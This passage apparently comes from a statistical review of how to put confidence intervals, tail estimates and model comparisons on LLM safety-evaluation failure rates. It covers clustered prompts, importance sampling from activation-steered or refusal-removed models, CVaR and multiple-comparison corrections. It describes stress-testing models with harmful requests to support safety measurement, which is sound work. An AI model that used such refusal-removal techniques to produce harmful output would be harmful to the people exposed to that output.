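The bootstrap is likely to perform worse in a safety evaluation than in this test. The test spread true rates evenly, so only a tenth of them were within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where the collapse is most common. The even spread also matched the prior of the Bayesian intervals. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly with more data.

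In a study of text classifiers, Anglin examined rates closer to 0% or 100%. When the true failure rate was 5%, percentile intervals contained it 66% of the time with 20 observations and 38% with 10. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 64% with 20 observations and 40% with 10, so samples without failures, where the interval collapses to zero, account for nearly all of the shortfall. Adding one failure and one pass to the data brought coverage to about 95% or more at every rate and sample size in the study. Adding two of each sometimes overcorrected.

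The study included no failure rate below 5%, but coverage at lower rates is easy to calculate. With 400 prompts and a true rate just above 0.75%, 5% of evaluations find no failures, and in those evaluations the added-count interval narrowly misses the true rate. The interval's total coverage at that true rate is about 94%, which is acceptable.

Wilson intervals have a different weakness at very low rates. One failure in 400 prompts gives an interval from 0.044% to 1.4%. If the true rate is 0.04%, about 15% of evaluations will contain at least one failure, and their intervals will all lie entirely above the true rate. Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid this error, but a safety team may be willing to accept it because it makes the model look worse than it is.

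### What prompt families do to the bound

The bound of 0.75% assumes 400 independent prompts. If the prompts come in 40 families of ten, and all the prompts in a family pass or fail together, the evaluator has tested only 40 independent cases, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. This larger bound is valid for any correlation within families, as long as the families are independent draws. This holds because a family is at least as likely to contain a failure as any given prompt in it is to fail.

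For correlations in between, a common shortcut divides n by the design effect and applies the exact bound to the result. Kaur advises against it, because an effective sample size is not a count of trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model. In this model each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean r. If two prompts in a family have correlation ρ, and d = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that a family of m prompts has no failures is

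product over j = 0, …, m − 1 of [ d(1 − r) + j ] / (d + j)

Raising this to the power of the number of families and setting the result to 0.05 gives the bound on r. For no failures in 40 families of ten, the one-sided 95% bounds are:

| ρ | Design-effect shortcut | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

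The shortcut is too cautious here because the design effect is based on variance, which depends heavily on families with many failures, while the bound depends only on how often a family has any failure.

If an evaluation finds no failures, the evaluator can't estimate how strongly failures cluster, and so can't tell which row applies. The evaluator has to take ρ from an earlier model that failed on these prompts, or from a similar prompt set, and report the value. Without such evidence, only the 7.2% figure is safe to report.

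Anglin's bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. Its version for grouped data adds one invented family, made up of one failure and one pass, and then resamples families. For an evaluation with 40 families of ten and no failures, the upper end of the interval is about 0.8% regardless of the correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0.2 and the true rate is 0.8%, 18% of evaluations will have no failures, and all of their intervals will miss the true rate.

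With some failures in the data, better options exist. Anglin simulated about 30 texts from each person, with a true success rate of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1. An interval that ignored the grouping covered the truth only about 65% of the time. For 20 people, coverage rose to 94.7% with an adjusted sample size:

n* = (n / design effect) × (1.96 / t)²

where t is the multiplier from the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of families. This n* replaces n in the Wilson formula, or in the similar Agresti–Coull formula, and k becomes the observed rate times n*. In the 400-prompt example with ρ = 0.2, n* is about 134 and the Wilson interval for the 6% rate is 3.1% to 11.4%.

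The added-count bootstrap had 91.7% coverage when it resampled only people, and 94.7% when it resampled both people and their texts. Anglin therefore recommends resampling both levels when groups are large and no formula is available. Resampling both levels counts the variation within groups twice, which widens the interval here by about 10%. That happens to be the correction needed with 20 groups, but it may not be right for other numbers of groups.

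Bowyer and colleagues fitted a Bayesian beta-binomial model with priors for both the overall rate and the correlation. It was the only method they compared on grouped questions that had the right coverage at all sample sizes. But they generated the test data with the same distribution of correlations that the model assumed, an advantage that no evaluator has in practice.

### What a clean result can establish

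Kaur calculates how many prompts an evaluator must run without a failure to support a given claim about the failure rate. A model with a failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in 299 prompts, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. At a rate of 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 2,995 prompts. These figures come from the same equation as the rule of three, solved for the number of prompts instead of the failure rate.

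They don't give the probability that the model is safe, which also depends on how plausible each failure rate was beforehand. Kaur therefore also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief. The comparison is between a rate p and half that rate, and a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of p by

[ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]^n

The required numbers of clean, independent prompts are:

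| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| A model with rate p passes cleanly less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 |
| The odds of p against p/2 fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 |

The shift in odds needed to justify deployment depends on how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and both rates seemed equally likely at first, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall by a factor of 100.

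AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a clean result to lower the odds tenfold when the failure rate in question is 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts, and a clean result would lower the odds only by a factor of 1.3. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, even a clean result on all of them can't halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that certifying safety against such rare failures requires evidence other than a clean benchmark.

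Kaur also finds that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence against a 1% failure rate than a single failure is. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure favours the lower rate of 0.5%, though less strongly than no failures would. This doesn't mean that a clean evaluation cancels out a failure found elsewhere.

Kaur's analysis is a single-author preprint. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the core bound dates from 1983. The sample sizes are arithmetically correct, but Kaur assumed the failure rates rather than measuring them, so an evaluator can't determine from the paper which column applies to a particular kind of harm.

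### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers may be able to test a model on a few thousand prompts, but rarely on a few million. Some therefore estimate the rate of rare failures indirectly, which requires further assumptions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for failures that one response per prompt would miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Many of the requests that looked safe therefore had a small failure probability rather than none, though the 74% is not a failure rate because each request had 10,000 chances to produce a harmful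 answer.

Importance sampling can estimate such a probability with far fewer responses. The researchers first made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which made harmful answers more common. They then sampled K responses from the unsafe version and corrected for the change:

p(x) ≈ (1/K) × sum over harmful responses of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

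Suppose that 200 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model is 4,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 200 / 4,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred responses from the original model would most likely have contained no failure. In tests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

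The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harmful answers. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. If it rarely produces some of them, most samples will miss those and the estimate will usually be too low. A bootstrap of the same responses can't reveal the missing answers, just as it can't find failures in an evaluation that recorded none.

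Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. Importance sampling, like collecting repeated responses, reduces only the response variance, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate for the source distribution still has to average over many prompts and resample those prompts.

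Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate from models that fail more often. They mixed the next-word scores of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, producing a series of intermediate models. They measured how often these models complied with a harmful request, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extended the line to the original model. For example, if the rate falls from 10% to 1% over one stretch of the series, the line predicts 0.1% after another stretch of equal length.

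They tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, predicting which of these it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. Their score measures how well a method ranks requests, so a method could score well even if all its estimated rates were wrong by the same factor. The straight line is an empirical regularity, and they note that it may not hold elsewhere. An interval from resampling the fitted points would not account for that risk.

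In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) estimate how many responses a prompt can receive before the first unsafe one. They train a model to predict this number, then calibrate it on separate prompts, for which they can generate only a limited number of responses. To calibrate it, they estimate how often the first unsafe response came earlier than predicted, correcting for prompts that received too few responses to tell. This gives a lower bound for each new prompt, designed to hold for 90% of prompts.

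The calibration and future prompts must come from the same distribution, and the number of responses per prompt must not depend on the outcomes. Responses to the same prompt are allowed to depend on each other. In a test of Llama 3.2 1B on about 99,000 sentence openings, with an automatic toxicity classifier as the judge, the bounds held for close to 90% of prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that this figure is an average, so it may not hold for a subgroup, such as the prompts with the highest bounds.

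These bounds can't replace an interval for the failure rate. If the bound is 1,000 responses for every prompt, it can hold for 90% of prompts even if the other 10% fail every time, which would make the failure rate 10%.

### Which interval to use

For a plain failure rate, the choice of method depends on the number of failures and on whether the prompts are independent. If the prompts come in families, the evaluator should count the families with at least one failure, because 20 failures in two families are weak evidence about other families.

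| Count | Independent prompts | Prompts in families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, about 3/n | Beta-binomial bound with a stated ρ, or 1 − 0.05^(1/F) for F families if nothing is known about ρ |
| 1 to 20 | Clopper–Pearson if n is below 50 or coverage must be guaranteed, otherwise Wilson | Wilson with the adjusted sample size n* |
| More than 20 | Wilson or percentile bootstrap | Family bootstrap with at least 40 families, otherwise the clustered standard error with a t multiplier |

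The cut-offs are rough. At 20 expected failures, the percentile bootstrap's coverage is still slightly below 95%, and the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute. The Wilson interval's coverage can also fall below 95% in small samples. Anglin found coverage as low as 89% with 11 observations.

The 24 failures in the example fell in 11 families, so the middle row applies, and the interval is 3.1% to 11.4%, as computed above. An evaluator can estimate the design effect by dividing the clustered standard error by the ordinary one and squaring the result. If only two or three families contain failures, this ratio is too noisy to use, and the evaluator should assume a value of ρ, as in the clean case.

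Some statistics, such as a rate reweighted to a different mix of prompts, have no formula for a confidence interval. When failures are few, the bootstrap with one added failure and one added pass is a reasonable choice for these statistics. The exception is an evaluation with no failures whose prompts are grouped into families, where the upper end of the interval can be far too low.

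## Worst-case statistics and comparisons between models

A failure rate of 6% can describe a model that fails occasionally on every kind of prompt, or one that is safe on most prompts and fails almost every time on a few. Evaluators therefore also report statistics about the worst prompts, the worst category or repeated attempts. The bootstrap procedure is the same for all these statistics, but it doesn't always give a valid interval.

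| Statistic | Data needed | Does the bootstrap work? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of prompt-level risk | Graded scores or repeated responses | Yes, but extreme quantiles are noisy |
| CVaR (average over the worst prompts) | Graded scores or repeated responses | Yes, if the worst fraction contains a few dozen prompts |
| Highest risk of any prompt | Graded scores or repeated responses | No |
| Chance of at least one failure in k responses | At least k responses per prompt | Yes |
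| Worst category's rate | One label per prompt, with categories | Only if one category is clearly the worst |

### Quantiles and maxima

Prompt-level risk is either a severity score for the response or the failure probability p(x), which the evaluator estimates from repeated responses. Its 95th percentile is the value that 5% of prompts exceed. One yes-or-no label per prompt isn't enough to estimate this percentile, because every quantile of those labels is 0 or 1.

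The bootstrap works best for averages and smooth functions of averages. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, notes that quantiles are neither. A quantile depends only on the few scores near it, so it jumps from one observed score to another between resamples. With 400 independent prompts, the percentile interval for the 95th percentile runs from about the 30th-highest score to the 12th-highest. For the 99th percentile, it runs from the ninth-highest to the highest. The true 99.9th percentile lies above every observed score in 67% of such samples.

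*Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (2020) proves that the ordinary bootstrap is valid for a high quantile if the number of observations above it keeps growing as the sample grows. In practice, this means choosing a quantile with at least about 20 prompts above it.

For the maximum, the bootstrap fails at any sample size. The probability that a resample contains the highest-scoring prompt is

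1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. In 63% of resamples, then, the maximum is exactly the observed one, and in the rest it is lower. Horowitz gives the example of scores spread evenly between 0 and an unknown upper limit. The observed maximum always lies below that limit, and no resample can exceed the observed maximum, so the percentile interval never contains the limit. Taking smaller resamples can repair this in some cases, as the next section explains.

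*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) gives a similar warning about the expected maximum of many draws, such as the worst result among the next 10,000 prompts. If the sample lacks the population's true maximum, the estimated distribution of the largest draw becomes completely wrong as the number of draws grows.

Estimating such extremes requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the highest p(x) among up to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The prompts asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. To measure very small probabilities without generating thousands of responses, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful answer. They converted each probability to the score −log(−log p(x)), fitted a straight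 line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts above them, and extended the line.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues caution that a line through ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample. Resampling the prompts would show that sensitivity, but not whether the line continues beyond the data.

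### CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It uses all the scores in the tail, so it is more stable than a single extreme quantile. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) gives the standard definition as an average of quantiles:

CVaR = (1/α) × integral of the u-th quantile, for u from 1 − α to 1

For yes-or-no labels, the quantile is 1 over the top fraction p of cases, where p is the failure rate, and 0 elsewhere. The integral is therefore the smaller of p and α, which gives

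CVaR = min(1, p/α)

With one label per prompt, CVaR adds no information beyond the failure rate, so calling it a worst-case measure would be misleading. For example, a 6% failure rate always gives a CVaR of 30% at α = 0.2 and 100% at α = 0.06 or below. CVaR can still bound the failure rate under some distribution shifts, which a later section covers.

Some papers define CVaR as the average of all scores at or above the (1 − α) quantile. This matches the average of the top αn scores when scores are continuous, but not when many are tied. In the example with α = 0.2, the 80th percentile of the labels is 0, so every prompt is at or above it and the "worst-case" average is 6%. The evaluator should instead sort the scores and average exactly the top αn.

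Repeated responses make CVaR informative, but they also introduce a bias. Suppose every prompt has the same 6% chance of failure, so the true CVaR is 6% at any α. With five responses per prompt, some prompts will fail once or twice by chance, and the worst fifth of prompts will show a failure rate of about 23%. With 100 responses per prompt, the figure is still about 9.5%. A bootstrap interval doesn't correct this bias, because every resample draws on the same chance results. A better method is to pick the worst prompts using half of the responses and estimate their failure rate from the other half. This estimate can be somewhat too low, since the chosen prompts may not be the true worst ones.

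With accurate scores, the bootstrap works for CVaR as long as the tail contains enough prompts. For independent prompts, the variance is approximately

[ variance within the tail + (1 − α)(CVaR − threshold)² ] / (αn)

where the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile. The divisor is αn, the number of prompts in the tail, so 400 prompts at α = 0.05 give only about the precision of 20. Each resample must select its own worst prompts. If the evaluator selects them once and resamples only those, the interval omits the second term and is too narrow.

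### At least one failure in k responses

Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If responses to the same prompt x are independent and each fails with probability p(x), the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k, which the evaluator averages over prompts. Davidov and colleagues point out that the number of responses up to the first unsafe one then follows a geometric distribution with parameter p(x).

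The overall failure rate doesn't determine the average chance that a prompt fails at least once in ten attempts. If 6% of all attempts on 400 prompts fail, that average is 6% when the same 24 prompts always fail and the rest never do, but 46% when every prompt has an independent 6% chance of failing on each attempt.

The calculation is simpler for ten *different* prompts drawn independently from the source distribution. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − r)^10, where r is the overall failure rate, regardless of how failures are spread across prompts. By the same formula, an evaluation with no failures gives little information about heavy use. The upper bound from 400 clean prompts is 0.75%, and at that rate the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 prompts fails is over 99.9%.

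To estimate the chance for k attempts from K recorded responses, of which f failed, the evaluator can calculate the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain a failure:

1 − C(K − f, k) / C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one failure in ten responses and k = 5, the result is 50%. Inserting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 41%, which is too low on average.

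The bootstrap works here because the worst-case statistic is an average of one number per prompt. As with an ordinary failure rate, the evaluator should resample only the prompts. If a prompt failed once in five responses, redrawing those five with replacement would miss the failure 33% of the time and shift the whole bootstrap distribution downwards. Minder and colleagues, who score some tests by the worst of several responses, say their intervals don't capture the effect of resampling those responses. For an average over prompts, however, resampling whole prompts already includes that effect.

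More attempts can only make a model look worse on this measure, never better. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on about 90 prompts, first with three responses to each prompt and then with up to 100. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. The extra attempts alone would produce this result, so such figures are comparable only when the number of attempts per prompt (k) is the same.

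### The worst category

In the 400-prompt evaluation, category C has the highest failure rate, at 15%. The highest of several observed rates is likely to overstate that category's true rate, because a category can rank highest partly by chance. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as high as the maximum of the true values. For example, if ten categories of 40 prompts each all have a true failure rate of 6%, the highest observed rate will average about 12%.

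Bootstrapping the highest failure rate adds the selection bias a second time, because the maximum is taken again in each resample. If one category's rate is far above the rest, that category has the highest rate in nearly every resample, and the interval is close to the ordinary interval for that category. If several categories are nearly tied, the percentile interval is unreliable because the maximum is not a smooth function of the rates where they tie.

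A simple remedy is to make the intervals wide enough to hold for all categories at once. With three categories, each gets a 98.3% interval, so the chance that any of the intervals misses its true rate is at most 5%. Category C's Wilson interval then widens from 8.8%–24.4% to 7.8%–26.9%, if its prompts are independent. This interval is valid no matter which category turned out worst.

Other corrections can give narrower intervals. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a version of the simultaneous interval whose multiplier comes from the distribution of the largest of several normal variables. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticizes several older methods for widening the interval by the same amount even when the winner is obvious. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) favours conditional intervals, which guarantee coverage for the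 particular winner selected rather than on average over all possible winners. For most safety evaluations, retesting the worst category on new prompts is easier to explain and needs no correction.

Claiming that *every* category's failure rate is below some limit also requires no correction. If we claim that every rate is below 10% only when each category's own one-sided 95% upper bound is below 10%, the chance of making that claim wrongly is at most 5%, however many categories there are.

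In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, for example, Microsoft researchers Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label 1,250 prompts and responses in four categories of harm. When labelers judged a prompt's sexual content harmful, the response was harmful in the same category 24.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for hate, self-harm and violence. The differences remained above zero after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Sexual content also had the highest rate, 27.1%, in a separate test with 600 public prompts and six models. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a language model did the labeling in the second test, but a category that had ranked first by luck would be unlikely to do so again.

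### SHARP: comparing models by their worst 5% of prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to 11 language models. Each model responded once to the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Separate instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rated the responses for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, without being told which model had written them.

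For each of these four dimensions, the researchers combined the three judges' ratings into a score h between 0 and 1, using a formula whose result lies between the average and the highest rating. They then added the dimensions on a logarithmic scale:

risk score = sum of −log(1 − h) over the four dimensions

A response with h = 0.5 on every dimension has a risk score of about 2.8. The main statistic is the CVaR of this score at α = 0.05, the average over each model's worst 45 or so prompts. The researchers drew 10,000 resamples of the prompts and used the same draw for all 11 models. The results, with 95% intervals, were:

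| Model | Mean risk score | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 (0.13–0.19) | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.39–0.52) | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 (0.49–0.63) | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 (0.67–0.83) | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) |
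| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 (1.19–1.41) | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 (1.20–1.45) | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 (1.82–2.12) | 7.93 (6.65–9.33) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 (2.00–2.31) | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) |

The researchers computed an interval for the difference in CVaR between each pair of models. The interval excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs. The other 11 pairs included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B, with a difference of −0.03 (−0.89 to 0.65), and the two Llama models, with a difference of 0.46 (−1.36 to 2.44).

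The main text sorts models into risk tiers by whether their individual intervals overlap, although an appendix correctly says that overlap is not a valid test. The published intervals overlap for 14 pairs of models, and in at least three of those pairs the test of differences finds a difference between the models.

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide worst-case behaviour. Their results give only modest support for this, because the mean and the CVaR rank the 11 models in the same order, except that two neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swap places. The models also have a smaller relative spread on CVaR, where the highest value is five times the lowest, than on the mean, where it is about 14 times the lowest.

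The researchers state that their scores are "not calibrated probabilities of real-world harm", so a CVaR of 8.4 can't be translated into a failure rate, and the comparisons hold only for these prompts and judges. The researchers also acknowledge that the intervals don't account for distribution shift. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the bootstrap treated each prompt as independent even though some came from BBQ, a bias benchmark that uses templates.

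### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose that a second model answers the 400 prompts and fails on 14 of them, compared with 24 for the first, and that ten prompts make both models fail:

| | Second model fails | Second model passes |
|---|---|---|
| First model fails | 10 | 14 |
| First model passes | 4 | 372 |

The difference is 2.5 percentage points. Only the 18 prompts on which the models disagree contribute to it. If b prompts fail only with the first model and c only with the second, then

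standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

which is 1.05 points here, and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 4.6 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing would add the variances of the two rates, get a standard error of 1.50 points and report an interval from −0.4 to 5.4. The paired interval is narrower because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference.

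A paired bootstrap draws one set of prompts per resample and computes both models' rates on it. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which compares methods for making text generation safer, does this and also matches the random seeds. The separate intervals for the two models in the example, 3.7%–8.3% and 1.7%–5.3%, overlap even though the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses the exact McNemar test for such comparisons. If the models were equally safe, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then have a probability (p value) of 0.031.

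Both the interval and the test assume independent prompts. If the disagreements cluster in families, the evaluator should resample families, again using the same draw for both models. A design effect of only 1.5 for the differences would widen the interval to about 0.0 to 5.0 points, making the evidence for a difference borderline.

Pairing helps much less with the worst cases, because each model has its own worst prompts. For the six unresolved pairs that SHARP reports in detail, the paired intervals range from 11% narrower to 3% wider than combining the two models' separate intervals would give. In the 400-prompt example, pairing narrows the interval by 30%.

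The scoring rule can matter more than any of this. In Broadwater's test, Gemma 3N E4B failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful responses counted as failures. The ratio rose to 11.4 when failures to refuse also counted, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted as well. A bootstrap keeps the scoring rule fixed, so its interval doesn't reflect such changes.

### Correcting for many comparisons

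An evaluator who compares many models will find some differences by luck. In 20 independent comparisons of equally safe models, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same guarantee, a chance of at most 5% of any false finding, but misses fewer real differences. It works as follows:

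1. Sort the m p values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, down to 1 for the largest.
3. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.

Holm's method adjusts p values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.031 to 0.012, 0.040 and 0.040, so all three stay below 0.05. Bonferroni would give 0.012, 0.060 and 0.093. Hu and colleagues combine Holm's method with the McNemar test to compare their six models. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of reported findings that are false, which suits a first screening of many categories.

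In *evalci*, a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were significant at the 0.05 level before Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, but not after it. Only total scores were public, so he couldn't use a paired test, which would probably have separated more of the models.

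SHARP separates 44 of the 55 model pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons. If all 11 models had been equally risky, about three pairs would have looked different by chance. SHARP also reports Holm-corrected Wilcoxon tests, which separated 48 pairs. But these tests measure whether one model tends to score higher across all prompts, so they don't confirm the differences in the worst 5%.

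The bootstrap can also produce intervals that hold for all comparisons at once:

1. In each resample, compute every difference and subtract the observed difference.
2. Divide each result by its standard error and record the largest absolute value.
3. Use the 95th percentile of these largest values in place of 1.96 in every interval.

Bootstrapping the maximum difference between models takes account of the correlations between comparisons, so the intervals are usually narrower than Bonferroni's. This method doesn't fail like the bootstrap of the single worst prompt, because each difference is an average over many prompts. *Slightly Conservative Bootstrap for Maxima of Sums* (2020) shows that, with a small safety margin, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of averages. When failures are rare, the averages are far from normal and the method needs more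 prompts.

The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report. A single comparison planned in advance, such as a new version against the current one, needs no correction. Correcting more heavily than necessary makes a real increase in safety failures easier to miss.

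## What variation across prompt subsets shows

The bootstraps in the previous sections drew as many prompts as the evaluation contained. Some evaluators instead draw many smaller subsets, compute the failure rate on each, and report how much it varies. If the subsets are random, this spread reflects ordinary sampling error and depends on the subset size, so a small spread is not evidence that the result would hold for other kinds of prompts. Subsets chosen to differ, for example in language or source, give some evidence about distribution shift, but only for kinds of prompts that the evaluation already contains.

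### Random subsets

The procedure is short:

1. Choose a subset size m, smaller than the number of prompts n.
2. Draw m prompts at random without replacement, so that no prompt appears twice in a subset.
3. Compute the failure rate on the subset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and report the mean, standard deviation and upper percentiles of the B rates.

In the 400-prompt evaluation with 24 failures, subsets of 50 prompts have a mean failure rate of 6% and a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. The middle 95% of subset rates runs from 0% to 12%, and the 99th percentile is 14%.

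The mean adds nothing, since it always equals the overall rate apart from simulation error. With one label per prompt, the standard deviation doesn't require any subsets either. It follows from the formula

standard deviation = √( r(1 − r)/m × (n − m)/(n − 1) )

where r is the observed failure rate. Suppose that one team wrote 400 prompts in English about a single topic, and another wrote 400 prompts in 20 languages about everything from fraud to self-harm. If each team finds 24 failures, random subsets have exactly the same spread in both evaluations. The 3.1 points are the noise of a 50-prompt test, slightly reduced because the subsets come from a pool of only 400. They would be 5.2 points for subsets of 20 and 0.7 points for subsets of 300, with no change in the model or the prompts.

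*RAS* (2026), which scores a model's safety from its internal activations, uses random subsets appropriately, to help judge whether the 11 prompts of each type in its main experiments were enough. The researchers drew subsets of different sizes from pools of 200 safe, 200 unsafe and 200 jailbreak prompts. The average score stayed close to the value for the full pool, while the spread shrank as the subsets grew. The researchers present 11 prompts per type as a compromise between stability and cost.

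Part of the shrinkage is automatic, because a subset that contains the whole pool can't vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), for example, compares the majority label from a few responses to a prompt with the majority label from all 20. One response agreed with the full set 92.5% of the time, three agreed about 95% of the time, and 20 agreed 100% of the time "by construction". These figures measure agreement with the 20 recorded responses, which only estimate the model's long-run behaviour.

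The worst subset is an even less useful statistic, because it depends on how many subsets the evaluator draws. For subsets of 50 from the example, the typical (median) worst rates are:

| Number of subsets B | Typical worst failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 20% |

With enough draws, one subset would contain all 24 failures, and the worst rate would reach 48%. A percentile such as the 95th stabilizes as B grows, but it still depends on m.

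If the prompts come in families, the evaluator should draw whole families here too. In the earlier example, where the 24 failures fall in 11 of the 40 families, the failure rates of five-family subsets have a standard deviation of 5.3 points instead of 3.1.

### Rescaling the spread to the full sample

The spread of subset rates can still give an interval for the full evaluation. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so multiplying the spread across subsets of m prompts by √(m/n) estimates the sampling error for all n prompts.

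Statisticians use two versions of this method. Subsampling draws the m prompts without replacement, as above. The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws them with replacement, so a prompt can appear more than once. For the 400-prompt evaluation, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

| m | Without replacement | With replacement | Without, times √(m/n) | With, times √(m/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
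| 50 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.19 |

The last column recovers the ordinary standard error, 1.19 points, at every m. Without replacement, the rescaled value is too small unless m is a small part of n. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, give the size of the shortfall. Drawing without replacement multiplies the variance by

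1 − (m − 1)/(n − 1)

and dividing by this factor corrects it. The shortfall can matter in practice. In their simulation with 50 observations and m = 16, nominal 90% intervals for a standard deviation had 82% coverage without replacement and 88% with it.

For a 95% interval, the evaluator rescales the distances between the subset percentiles and the observed rate r:

lower end = r − √(m/n) × (97.5th percentile − r)

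upper end = r + √(m/n) × (r − 2.5th percentile)

The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval because, if estimates sometimes land far above the rate they are estimating, the true rate may be far below r. With m = 50 and percentiles of 0% and 12%, the interval is 3.9% to 8.1%. Correcting for sampling without replacement widens it to 3.7% to 8.3%, the same interval the simple formula gave earlier.

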